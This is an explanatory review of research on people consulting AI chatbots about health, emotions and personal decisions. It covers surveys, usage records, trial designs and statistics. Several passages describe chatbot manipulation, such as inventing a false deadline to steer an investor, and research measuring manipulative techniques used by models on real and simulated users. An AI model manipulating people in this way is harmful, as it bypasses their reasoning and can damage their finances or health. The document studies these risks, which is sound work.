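# How people use AI chatbots in high-stakes situations, and what makes a society resilient to the harms

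## What does this research study, and why?

Research on AI chatbots in high-stakes situations examines what happens when people consult chatbots about their health, money, relationships or a personal crisis. Chatbots, also called conversational AI, are systems that converse with people using a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. They include general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion products such as Character.AI, where users talk with a fictional character. Psychologists, doctors, economists and computer scientists work on the subject. In the last few years, governments have added a wider concern, societal resilience, or how well a whole population copes with the harms.

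A young man with a severe headache after a night out with friends might type his symptoms into a chatbot and ask whether he should go to hospital. He probably has a hangover, but a sudden, severe headache can also be the first sign of bleeding on the brain, which can kill.

This research studies whether the answer he gets is right, what he does with it, and what happens when millions of people ask. He may misread good advice, ignore it, or follow bad advice. The accuracy of the answer alone doesn't determine what happens to him, since his flatmate may call an ambulance despite a wrong answer, or he may go back to bed despite a right one. A chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would almost never miss a bleed, but it would fill emergency departments with people with hangovers, and nobody could see that problem by reading any one conversation.

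The young man is fictional. Doctors wrote his case for a randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the conditions. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the trial, led by Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute. Nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios online, which ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening haemorrhage, according to Reuters (2026). One group used a chatbot, while a control group used ordinary means such as a web search or their own judgement. The models did well when the researchers tested them alone, but the people who used them made no better decisions than the control group. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and newer systems are far better, so the trial is poor evidence of how accurate chatbots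 are today. It is better evidence that people can use an accurate model and still not be well advised.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) had already set out a framework with much the same separation between what a system can produce, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. In the case of misinformation, a test can show that a model makes false statements, but whether readers believe them depends on who reads them and where, and whether public knowledge suffers depends on things like fact-checkers and trusted media. The team collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that it knew of up to October 2023 and found that most tested only the model. Evaluations of how people interact with these systems, and of wider effects on society, were rare.

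### What the terms mean

A sensitive context is a conversation in which bad advice or undue influence could seriously harm the user's health, money, safety or relationships. The topic alone often doesn't reveal these stakes. A question about headaches may be biology homework, while a question about phone settings may come from a woman who suspects that her ex-partner is tracking her. *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*, a news release from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, is about people in her position.

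Over-reliance means acting on a chatbot's output when it is wrong, or when one's own judgement or another source would have been better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. People may follow advice they half doubt because they are in a hurry, or trust a chatbot completely and never act on its advice. The young man could die from either over-reliance or under-reliance. He over-relies if the chatbot wrongly blames the drink and he stays home because of it, and under-relies if it correctly urges him to go to hospital and he doesn't go.

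All this is clearest when someone can establish the right answer, which isn't possible for a decision like whether to leave a husband. Ibrahim and colleagues think over-reliance is harder to detect in such decisions and may matter more, because the advice can shape a person's identity and autonomy.

Emotional dependence is an attachment to a chatbot strong enough that its absence causes distress, or that it displaces other support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied a Reddit community for users of Character.AI and found that negative posts spiked during service outages, with some users describing symptoms of withdrawal. People who post there are hardly typical users, so the posts are evidence that dependence exists but little evidence of how common it is. Questionnaires can also reach users who don't post on forums. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI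 Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a scale with statements such as "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life", and others about sadness and anxiety at losing the connection. The scale also counts regarding the AI as an emotional companion, which is a looser criterion than the definition above, since plenty of people could do without a companion they enjoy. A person can depend on a chatbot even if all its replies are sensible.

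Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, unlike persuasion by facts and reasons. Suppose a chatbot steers two savers towards the same investment fund. It shows one the fees and past returns, and falsely tells the other that the offer closes tonight. The false deadline is manipulation even if the fund does well. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the harm in the process, which is always present, from harm in the outcome, which may or may not follow. They point out that the European Union's AI Act is narrower, because it prohibits such techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A researcher using the Act's definition has to look for that actual or likely harm, whereas one using the broader definition can count attempts in a transcript.

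Societal resilience is a population's capacity to avoid, withstand, correct and recover from harms that come with widespread AI use. In the headache case, much of that capacity lies outside the chatbot. It could include a nurse phone line, friends who know the warning signs, a doctor who reports that several patients came in late because a chatbot had reassured them, and a company that reads the report and fixes the fault.

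### How the field took shape

People worried about relying too much on machines before chatbots existed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite 1997 work by the automation researchers Parasuraman and Riley, who described misuse (relying on a machine too much) and disuse (relying on it too little) as opposite failures. Language models made it possible to have fluent conversations with a machine about almost anything, including feelings. According to AISI, more than one in three people in the UK have turned to AI for company or emotional support.

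AISI dates from November 2023. In October 2024 it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 for work on what it called systemic AI safety, and in April 2025 it announced 20 recipients. The following month it published *Our Research Agenda*, which lists societal resilience as a new activity for 2025 alongside work on cyberattacks, crime and autonomous systems. AISI justified the new activity by saying it was unclear how critical sectors were using advanced AI, how fast adoption would be, and how resilient the country was.

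By the summer of 2025 there was a Societal Resilience team with a public plan, AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, and four priorities:

- Critical over-reliance, where dependence on AI for decisions about energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications could lead to accidents or widespread failures.
- Emotional dependence, where human-like features make users susceptible to manipulation and unhealthy attachment, young and vulnerable people in particular.
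- Fraud and crime, where criminals use AI for more convincing scams at greater speed and scale.
- Financial system instability, where AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) make interconnected decisions and could set off a crash.

Of these, only emotional dependence is directly about people who confide in chatbots. AISI is concerned here with over-reliance in control rooms more than among patients, although the behaviour is similar. Under AISI's agenda, a different team, Human Influence, studies whether asking an AI for advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. That team runs experiments on persuasion, deception and one-sided emotional bonds. AISI chose harms that current or near-term systems could cause and that it believed it could feasibly track and mitigate, so the list is not a ranking of the gravest dangers.

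The team also set itself four tasks, which the headache example can illustrate. The first is to map use, which would include finding out who asks chatbots about symptoms, including in ways the developers never planned for. The second is to measure vulnerability, which would mean working out whom bad advice would hurt most and whether many individual harms could cascade into problems for the health service. The third is to monitor the problem using indicators that would show it growing. The fourth is to test safeguards and policies to learn which ones work in practice.

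AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, published on 5 May 2026, announces an agreement covering methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. The agreement also covers research into societal resilience, specifically how conversational AI systems interact with users in sensitive contexts. Neither this announcement nor Microsoft's, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, defines "sensitive contexts", describes a study or gives a date for results. Microsoft promised to apply the lessons to its products and to share what it learns.

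As of mid-November 2026, AISI's blog listed nothing from the partnership beyond the original announcement, which was a statement of intent. The post closest in subject was a June one from the Human Influence team about RealityTest, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask. The blog does not list all of AISI's papers, so the partnership may have published elsewhere.

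Interest has spread well beyond Britain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers included Casper and Mindermann (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They made societal resilience a fourth pillar of AI safety research, alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control, because a growing number of misuse and malfunction incidents had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough. For mental health, they recommend real-world trials and a cautious, graduated rollout, on the model of clinical trials.

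### Why testing the model alone is not enough

It would be much cheaper to test models without studying the people who use them. Before release, a developer can ask a model thousands of questions, grade the answers, and catch many bad ones. Weidinger and colleagues call this kind of testing critical but insufficient.

Part of the trouble is that test questions usually include all the information the model needs, while patients often leave some out. In the University of Oxford trial, participants often didn't know what information the model needed, slight differences in wording produced very different answers, and many replies mixed good and bad advice that users struggled to tell apart. A better model might close some of this gap by asking about missing symptoms. That seems quite likely to help, but measuring how much requires a study with real users.

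Manipulation raises a different difficulty, because an attempt succeeds only if someone changes their mind. In experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. Counting manipulative sentences can therefore help identify attempts, but it can't measure their effect on people. Having another language model play the user doesn't solve this problem either, because the test is only as reliable as that model's imitation of a person.

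*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) studies how to detect risky relationships with AI companions. It starts from the problem that a single message gives only partial information about whether someone's use is compulsive or exclusive. "I missed talking to you" could come from someone making a joke, or from someone who has stopped seeing friends. Dependence takes time to show, so detecting it requires more of the conversation. To learn whether the chatbot has displaced other support, a researcher probably also needs to know about the rest of the person's life, much of which isn't in any transcript.

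Small tests can miss harms that appear at scale. Suppose a chatbot falsely reassures one in every thousand people who describe a dangerous symptom. A test with 200 such questions would most likely turn up no errors, but if a million people with dangerous symptoms asked, a thousand would get false reassurance. Some harms also can't be seen by looking at one user at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues worry about communities that adopt similar AI-generated advice and so make similar decisions, and about institutions that all deploy the same system and so share its weaknesses.

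### Who does the research

Universities run many of the studies with human participants, and some run surveys too. *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts's survey of the British public for the Oxford Internet Institute, found that users were increasingly turning to AI for personal support and emotional advice. Survey organisations such as the Pew Research Center and KFF, an American health-policy group, ask samples of the public about AI. Such surveys are the usual way to estimate how common a practice is, though they depend on what people remember and will admit.

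AI companies have their own research teams. Microsoft Research, for example, has a project on a chatbot for people in early cognitive decline, in which clinicians help design tests of its psychological safety. Companies can study models before release, and they hold the records of real conversations, which outsiders mostly see only when a company shares them. They also have a stake in the results. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro, but they published their testing protocols, so others can repeat the tests on other models. Company and outside researchers sometimes work together, as on the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose authors come from several universities, OpenAI, Apple and AISI.

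## Who brings sensitive matters to chatbots?

In surveys, roughly a third of American adults say they use chatbots for health information, and about the same share of people in the UK say they have used AI for emotional support or company. Personal matters usually make up a much smaller share of the conversations in companies' records, mostly because the surveys count people rather than conversations.

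### Surveys about health

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, such as working out what is causing a symptom. KFF (2026) found that 32% had asked an AI tool about their health in the past year, including 29% who asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. The shares were lower in a poll by Gallup and West Health (HealthDay, *One in Four Use AI for Health Information*, 2026) and in an earlier one by Pew (EMARKETER, *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*).

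| Survey | Dates | Sample | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Kikuchi and colleagues | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Sought physical or mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| West Health and Gallup, in HealthDay | October–December 2025 | Over 5,500 US adults | Use AI for physical or mental health information | 1 in 4 |
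| Pew, in EMARKETER | October 2025 | US adults | Use chatbots for health information often or extremely often | 7% |

Much of the difference between survey estimates comes from how the questions were asked. In the October 2025 survey, 59% said they never used chatbots for health information, so up to 41% did at least occasionally. Pew found a lower share in June 2026, though use probably didn't fall. Its survey first asked people whether they ever use a chatbot and put the health questions only to those who said yes, which excluded anyone who had tried one once and forgotten about it.

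The same filter makes some percentages easy to misread. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which prints the questions and raw results, reports that 50% use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, but that is 50% of chatbot users, or a quarter of all adults. Growth is also easy to misread. An earlier KFF poll found that 17% used chatbots for health at least once a month, which isn't comparable to the 32% who did so at any time in a year. Pew has better evidence of growth in chatbot use overall. In August 2024, 33% of adults said they had ever used a chatbot, and in June 2026, 51% said they do use them, which is, if anything, a stricter measure.

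None of this includes people who get AI health information without looking for it. In KFF's poll, 68% had used a search engine for health questions, and many search engines now show AI-written summaries.

Pew Research Center's *Asian Americans and younger adults are among the most likely*, a chart from the June survey, puts health use at 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those 65 and over. Health use is also higher among people with upper incomes (48%) than lower incomes (28%). KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, and that Black (21%) and Hispanic (19%) adults were more likely to have asked than White adults (12%). These groups overlap, since young and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured, and the poll reached only 234 people who had used AI for mental health, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.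 For physical health, KFF found no difference by race or insurance.

### Surveys about emotional support

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from 2,028 people in the UK, sampled to match the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for "emotional purposes", 8% weekly and 4% daily. This category covers companionship, emotional support and social interaction, so it includes both someone who complained to ChatGPT about a bad day and someone who talks to an AI partner every night.

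Enock and Margetts found that a similar share, 31%, used language models for personal and emotional support, but only among people who already used them at least weekly. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a 2024 survey of 3,270 UK adults, a third used chatbots that often. Together, these figures suggest about a tenth of all adults use them for such support, and probably somewhat more now that chatbot use has grown. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* gives a figure between that estimate and 31%. I am reluctant to treat any of these as the British figure.

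Young Americans are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support. Yet in Pew's June survey, 49% of adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% said they do more to help. The question was about people in general, and respondents may think their own use is different.

### What the conversation records show

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues studied OpenAI's own records up to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is nearly 50 million daily messages about relationships and personal reflection.

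Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a different definition, counting conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The company started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier found that about 6% of these met the definition. Of that group, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Requests for facts didn't count, so the 6% excludes people who asked whether two medicines interact, even if they were about to take both.

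A topic can make up a small share of conversations even when a large share of users raise it. Suppose 100 people each have 100 chatbot conversations a year, and 33 of the people ask about a health worry in three of theirs. A survey would find that 33% of people ask chatbots about their health, while in the company's records only 99 of 10,000 conversations, or about 1%, would be about health.

Records also give more weight to heavy users. If four people turn to AI for comfort every day and twenty do so five times a year, the daily users account for 1,460 conversations a year and the occasional users for 100. A random sample of these conversations would come mostly from the daily users, although a survey would find five times as many occasional ones. Surveys are better for estimating how many people might get one piece of bad advice, while records are more useful for studying what heavy use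 looks like.

The product matters as well. Microsoft researchers found that health was the most common topic on the phone version of Copilot, the company's general assistant. A follow-up, *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), sorted more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 by purpose. The sample was global and excluded business and school accounts. Over 40% of the conversations were requests for general information, and nearly one in five were about a particular person's symptoms or conditions. The second figure is probably too low, because a question counted as general, such as what high cholesterol means, may come from someone who has just opened a test result.

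A conversation's topic can also make professional work look like a personal problem. In an earlier study of Claude conversations, Anthropic found that some of those it classed as counselling came from people drafting clinical documents and assessment materials, presumably for their jobs.

### Why people choose a chatbot

Speed was the most common major reason people gave KFF for using AI for health. Among those who had done so in the past year, 65% said that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. For 41%, a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor, and for 36% it was feeling more comfortable looking it up privately. Only 18% said a major reason was that they thought the information was as reliable as a doctor's, but 65% said this was at least a minor reason.

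Cost and access matter to a minority of users, and much more to some groups than others. In KFF's poll, 19% of these users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a visit, rising to 32% of those with household incomes under $40,000. Having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for 38% of users under 30, compared with 6% of those 50 and over. Gallup found that among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 27% didn't want to pay for a visit and 14% were unable to. Some users who want a quick answer may also have an access problem, such as a three-week wait for an appointment.

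American patients often see their test results while they are still waiting for a doctor to explain them, and 28% of the users KFF surveyed called this a major reason for using AI. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes a 39-year-old woman in Alabama who used AI to understand her lab results.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that questions about symptoms and emotional health rise in the evening and at night. They suggest several causes, including that most clinics are closed, that people have more time to reflect, and that moods tend to worsen as the day goes on. People also ask fewer questions about work and study in the evening, which would raise the share of personal questions even if their number stayed the same.

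Other people turn to chatbots out of embarrassment. In Pew's June survey, 18% of adults said they use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Some people want help talking to others. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts about mental health, users described asking ChatGPT to draft messages for difficult conversations. One had dyslexia and ADHD and struggled to share thoughts confidently. Voice may make it easier to confide. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of chat histories that users donated, found that people who treated ChatGPT as a companion mostly spoke to it aloud. Participants discussed mental health with ChatGPT when they used it as a companion, and health and money when they used it as an adviser.

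### Asking for someone else

One in seven of the Copilot conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner. Surveys mostly miss the people being asked about. An 80-year-old man who has never opened a chatbot counts as a non-user, even if his daughter asks one about his medicines every week.

In some countries, women's health conversations with chatbots are more often about a dependent than men's are. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who also gave their age and gender. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. The figures were 9% and 4% in Pakistan, 6% and 1% in Brazil, and 3% for both in India.

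Asking on someone else's behalf adds a source of error. A mother can describe her baby's rash but not how it feels, and a son may not know which heart medication his father takes. Costa-Gomes and colleagues raise this as a safety concern, though their data can't show how often it leads to bad advice.

### What people disclose

Many people share medical data with AI despite worrying about its privacy. In a KFF survey, 41% of those who had used AI for health said they had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, which amounts to 13% of all adults. Of those who had uploaded it, 65% were concerned about its privacy, though only a quarter were very concerned. Pew asked respondents who used chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. 29% were extremely or very comfortable, 26% were not too or not at all comfortable,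 and most of the rest were in between.

In the 2024 UK survey, half of the weekly users said they removed identifying or sensitive details before typing, and most said they didn't share sensitive data at all. A majority didn't know that companies can use their conversations to train models, or that users can opt out. People can only report what they regard as sensitive, so someone who says they share nothing sensitive, and would never upload a medical record, may still describe a symptom, a marriage and a debt in one message. Some companies now promise not to train on conversations with their health products, but the promise doesn't cover a health question typed into an ordinary chatbot.

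These conversations also become data for usage studies. For the Copilot study, Microsoft's software removed names and contact details, and a language model then wrote a short summary of each conversation for analysis. The company says no researcher saw the raw text, and it did not classify the work as human-subjects research. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked people for consent and paid them, which is more transparent but leaves out anyone unwilling to share.

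Evidence on what people tell their doctors is weak. Particle News' *One Third of US Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a survey by Zocdoc, a company that books medical appointments, in which 23% of patients had hidden their AI use. Zocdoc also reported that 83% of clinicians had needed to correct AI errors. Both figures could be accurate, but Zocdoc has a commercial interest in patients seeing doctors. Without a clear account of whom it surveyed and how, its figures should count for less than Pew's or KFF's.

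### Where doctors are scarce

Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT use was growing faster in lower-income countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that a chatbot is more likely to replace a clinician than to supplement one in these countries, because clinicians are harder to reach. That is plausible, but their data are chat histories, which show what people asked and usually not whether a doctor was available or whether the person saw one.

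The histories do show that needs differ a good deal between countries. Health made up 11.6% of conversations in Brazil and 5.4% in Pakistan. Emotional wellbeing accounted for 17.2% of health conversations in Brazil but only 1.8% in Nigeria. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), a companion paper on the same histories, found that religious questions were a distinct use in Nigeria and Pakistan. It also found that the share of conversations in which users mainly express themselves, rather than ask for information or a finished task, grew over three years from a few per cent to about a fifth or more in every country.

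The participants were people who do small paid jobs online. Two-thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. They probably didn't include people like farmers living several hours from the nearest clinic, who would be most likely to use a chatbot in place of a doctor.

Some people in rich countries also use chatbots instead of seeing a professional. In KFF's poll, 58% of Americans who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had asked about mental health saw a professional. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked about physical health, and more than half of them (21% of the age group) had not followed up, though some will have had questions that didn't need a doctor.

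## How are the studies run, and what can each design show?

Surveys and chat records can show how people use chatbots, but measuring what difference a chatbot made usually requires a randomised trial. But most trials are too small to detect a rare harm, and they seldom include the people most at risk.

| Design | What researchers collect | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
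| Survey | Answers from a sample of the public | How many people say they do something | People forget, misjudge or hide what they do |
| Company records | Conversations from one product | What its users type, and when | The record stops when the person stops typing |
| Donated chat histories | All of a person's conversations with one chatbot, often over years | How someone's use changes, and what the chatbot could have known about them | Donors are volunteers, often paid ones |
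| Written test cases | A model's answers to invented cases | Whether the model gets a known answer right | The case includes facts that real users leave out |
| Simulated users | Conversations between two models | Faults that only appear over several messages | The simulator may not behave as people do |
| One-session trial | Choices people make after one conversation | The immediate effect, compared with some alternative | Participants may be acting a part, and slow effects don't show |
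| Trial over days or weeks | Repeated measurements of the same people | Effects that build up or fade | People drop out, and the model goes out of date |

### Surveys and chat records

People are poor judges of their own chatbot use. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 140,000 prompts from 52 people with what those people said about their use. Participants underestimated how often they asked the chatbot to make a judgement or decision for them, and the analysis of their prompts often surprised them.

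People seem to remember whether they used AI more reliably than what they used it for. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers allowed a randomly chosen group of students to use AI. This raised use by 66 percentage points according to ChatGPT logs, and by 61 points according to the students. But the students reported drafting and editing text with it less often than the logs showed.

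Paid respondents may also use a chatbot to fill in the survey. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 38.8% of respondents on the online panel MTurk admitted using AI to answer. Nobody admitted it on Prolific, the panel that several of the trials below recruited from. Both figures are uncertain, since some MTurk respondents may have ticked boxes at random and some Prolific respondents may have lied.

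Company records don't rely on users' memories, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, they often leave it unclear whether the user followed the advice. If the young man with the headache closes the app after reading the answer, his record looks the same whether he then goes to hospital or back to bed.

Donated histories also stop at the last message, but they let outside researchers follow one person over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked participants to download their ChatGPT histories, and a program on each participant's device removed names and email addresses before the researchers received the data. A language model then rated the safety of each health reply twice, first on its own and then using what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. For example, advice to try fasting is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder months ago.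 The extra context raised the share of conversations rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points, an increase that grading messages one at a time would miss. However, donors can delete conversations before sharing their history, and they probably delete the most embarrassing ones first.

Some researchers instead ask people to report harms. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathers 185 accounts from users and people who knew them. This method reaches people who would never join a trial, but it can't show how common harm is, because nobody knows how many similar users weren't harmed. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the accounts and Character.AI in 8%, but this may only be because far more people use ChatGPT.

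### Test cases and simulated users

A written test case needs an agreed right answer. For the Oxford trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues had three doctors write ten scenarios and revise them until all three agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the scenarios and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The team gave each model every scenario 60 times, so the results also show how much a model's answers vary.

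Test cases are inexpensive to run, and researchers can repeat them on each new model or change only one detail. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite work by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, who kept the clinical facts the same, varied the patient's social background, and found that the models' triage and referral advice changed. A test like this can demonstrate bias more clearly than real conversations can, since real patients differ in many ways at once. It can't show how often models give bad answers to real questions, because the patients are invented.

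Simulated users add the back-and-forth that a written case lacks. A researcher can tell one model to play a man who mentions his chest pain only if asked, then see whether the chatbot asks. Simulation is attractive for studying suicidal crises because no real person is harmed if the chatbot responds badly.

Simulated users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which compares simulations with 1,000 real conversations, warns that simulations may make chatbots look better than they are. It also warns against checking realism one conversation at a time. Each simulated patient might seem realistic even if,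 as a group, they are much slower to get frustrated, or more alike, than real patients.

Simulations can also overstate a problem. When Akbulut and colleagues tested a model for manipulation, it used more manipulative techniques on simulated users than on real ones. Researchers therefore can't correct for simulation by assuming that reality is always worse. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients were also poor predictors of how real people would do. Simulations are useful for finding faults, but researchers need real users to estimate how often those faults occur.

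### What random assignment protects

A woman who asks a chatbot about her debts and then pays them off might have paid them off anyway, since people who ask for advice are often ready to act. Random assignment deals with this by putting roughly equal numbers of such people in every group.

A randomized trial can show the effects only of what the researchers assigned. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an AISI trial in which 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and answered questions again two to three weeks later. People who said they had followed the advice also reported a greater improvement in well-being. But participants chose whether to follow it, so motivation could explain both that choice and the improvement.

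In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team asked people to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants in every group felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial can't separate the effect of repeated use from, say, the effect of growing used to the questionnaire.

The longest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it friendlier or more distant, at five levels, much as a drug trial compares doses. Participants couldn't easily undo this adjustment, whereas they could have talked a chatbot out of written instructions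 to be distant. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

A separate study gave 1,506 other people a single session. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparing a month's use with one session gives weaker evidence than the comparisons within each study. Still, some effects of friendliness appeared only in the month-long study.

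### Role-play and real need

The Oxford participants were pretending to be ill, which let the researchers score every decision against the doctors' answer. Someone who isn't in pain may describe symptoms carelessly and give up sooner, but a frightened person may explain things worse than a calm one, so it isn't obvious which way the pretence biases the result.

Participants in AISI's trial brought real problems with their health, careers or relationships, and their decisions affected their own lives. Because the researchers had no correct answers to compare those decisions with, the trial can show whether people followed the advice but not whether they were right to follow it.

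In their study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues invented two investment funds, had the model argue for one, and let participants stake a small bonus (£1 in the UK) on their chosen strategy. This is better than asking what people would do with imaginary money, but many people would gamble £1 on a fund they wouldn't trust with their savings.

### Compared with what?

A trial's control group determines what its results can show. In the AISI trial, the control group talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies. This separates the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of a pleasant chat. The trial can't show whether the chatbot was better than a friend, a counsellor or nothing at all, because it had no such comparison groups. The chatbot also gave the hobby group plenty of suggestions, so the trial is closer to a comparison of two kinds of advice than of advice with no advice.

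Bean and colleagues told their control group to use whatever they would normally use at home. This is probably the most useful comparison for a health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot, though AI-written summaries in search results are making it harder to run.

A persuasive control condition can also make a chatbot look weak. In the manipulation study, the control group read cards with one-sided arguments. The health supplement cards looked like focus group reviews, while the investment cards looked like analysts' opinions. The health cards were unusually persuasive, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why the model had less effect on health choices than on financial ones.

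### What people say and what they do

The AISI researchers asked people whether they had followed the advice, but nobody checked their answers. Some may have said yes to please the researchers. Others may have received advice so vague, such as to get more rest, that almost anything would count as following it.

Kirk and colleagues tested their questionnaire against behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could either finish or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. These people had reported much more sadness about their conversations ending than the others, which suggests that the questionnaire measured something real, although some of them surely said goodbye only to be polite.

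The two kinds of measure don't always agree. In the five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues found no difference between groups in how much people thought they had disclosed. But when they counted personal details in the messages, they found that disclosure grew faster among people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations. This count was one of many extra analyses, and the researchers did not adjust for how many they ran. With 20 such analyses at the usual 5% level, one would look significant by chance on average, so the finding needs repeating.

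### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually express the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. A trial needs about 21/d² people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level.

The 21 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, the 1.28 limits the risk of missing a real difference to 10%, and the 2 accounts for chance in both groups' averages. For a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, a modest effect, the formula gives 234 people per group. For a difference of 0.05, it gives about 8,400, because an effect a sixth of the size needs 36 times as many people.

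The formula assumes a single outcome. For their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues also wanted a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30, but they used a stricter threshold because they had many outcomes. Their simulations showed that they needed 380 people per group.

Measuring people both before and after the conversation can greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs. In the AISI trial, a person's well-being scores at different times had a correlation of at least 0.89, so most of the variation between people was there from the start. Adjusting for the starting score removes that variation. With a correlation of 0.89, detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 1,750 people per group instead of 8,400.

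Luettgau and colleagues tested three features at once, which let them use the same people for all three comparisons. They switched safety instructions, concrete advice and personal information on or off independently, which gave eight combinations. Each feature was on for about 1,000 people and off for another 1,000. The hobby group had only about 250 people, so comparisons with it are less precise. The team based its sample size on similar studies, not on a formal calculation.

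A study that finds "no difference" can rule out only effects outside its margin of error. Two to three weeks after the conversation, the gap in well-being between the advice groups and the hobby group was −0.02, with a plausible range of −0.07 to 0.04. That rules out a large average benefit or harm but not a small one, which could matter with over a billion people using chatbots.

### Why trials miss rare harms

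None of the 2,302 AISI participants reported exposure to harmful or distressing content, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.13%, or 1,300 people per million users. This limit comes from the chance that a study finds no cases of a harm. If the harm affects a fraction p of people, the chance that none of n participants experience it is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For this study, 3/n is 3/2,302, or about 0.13%.

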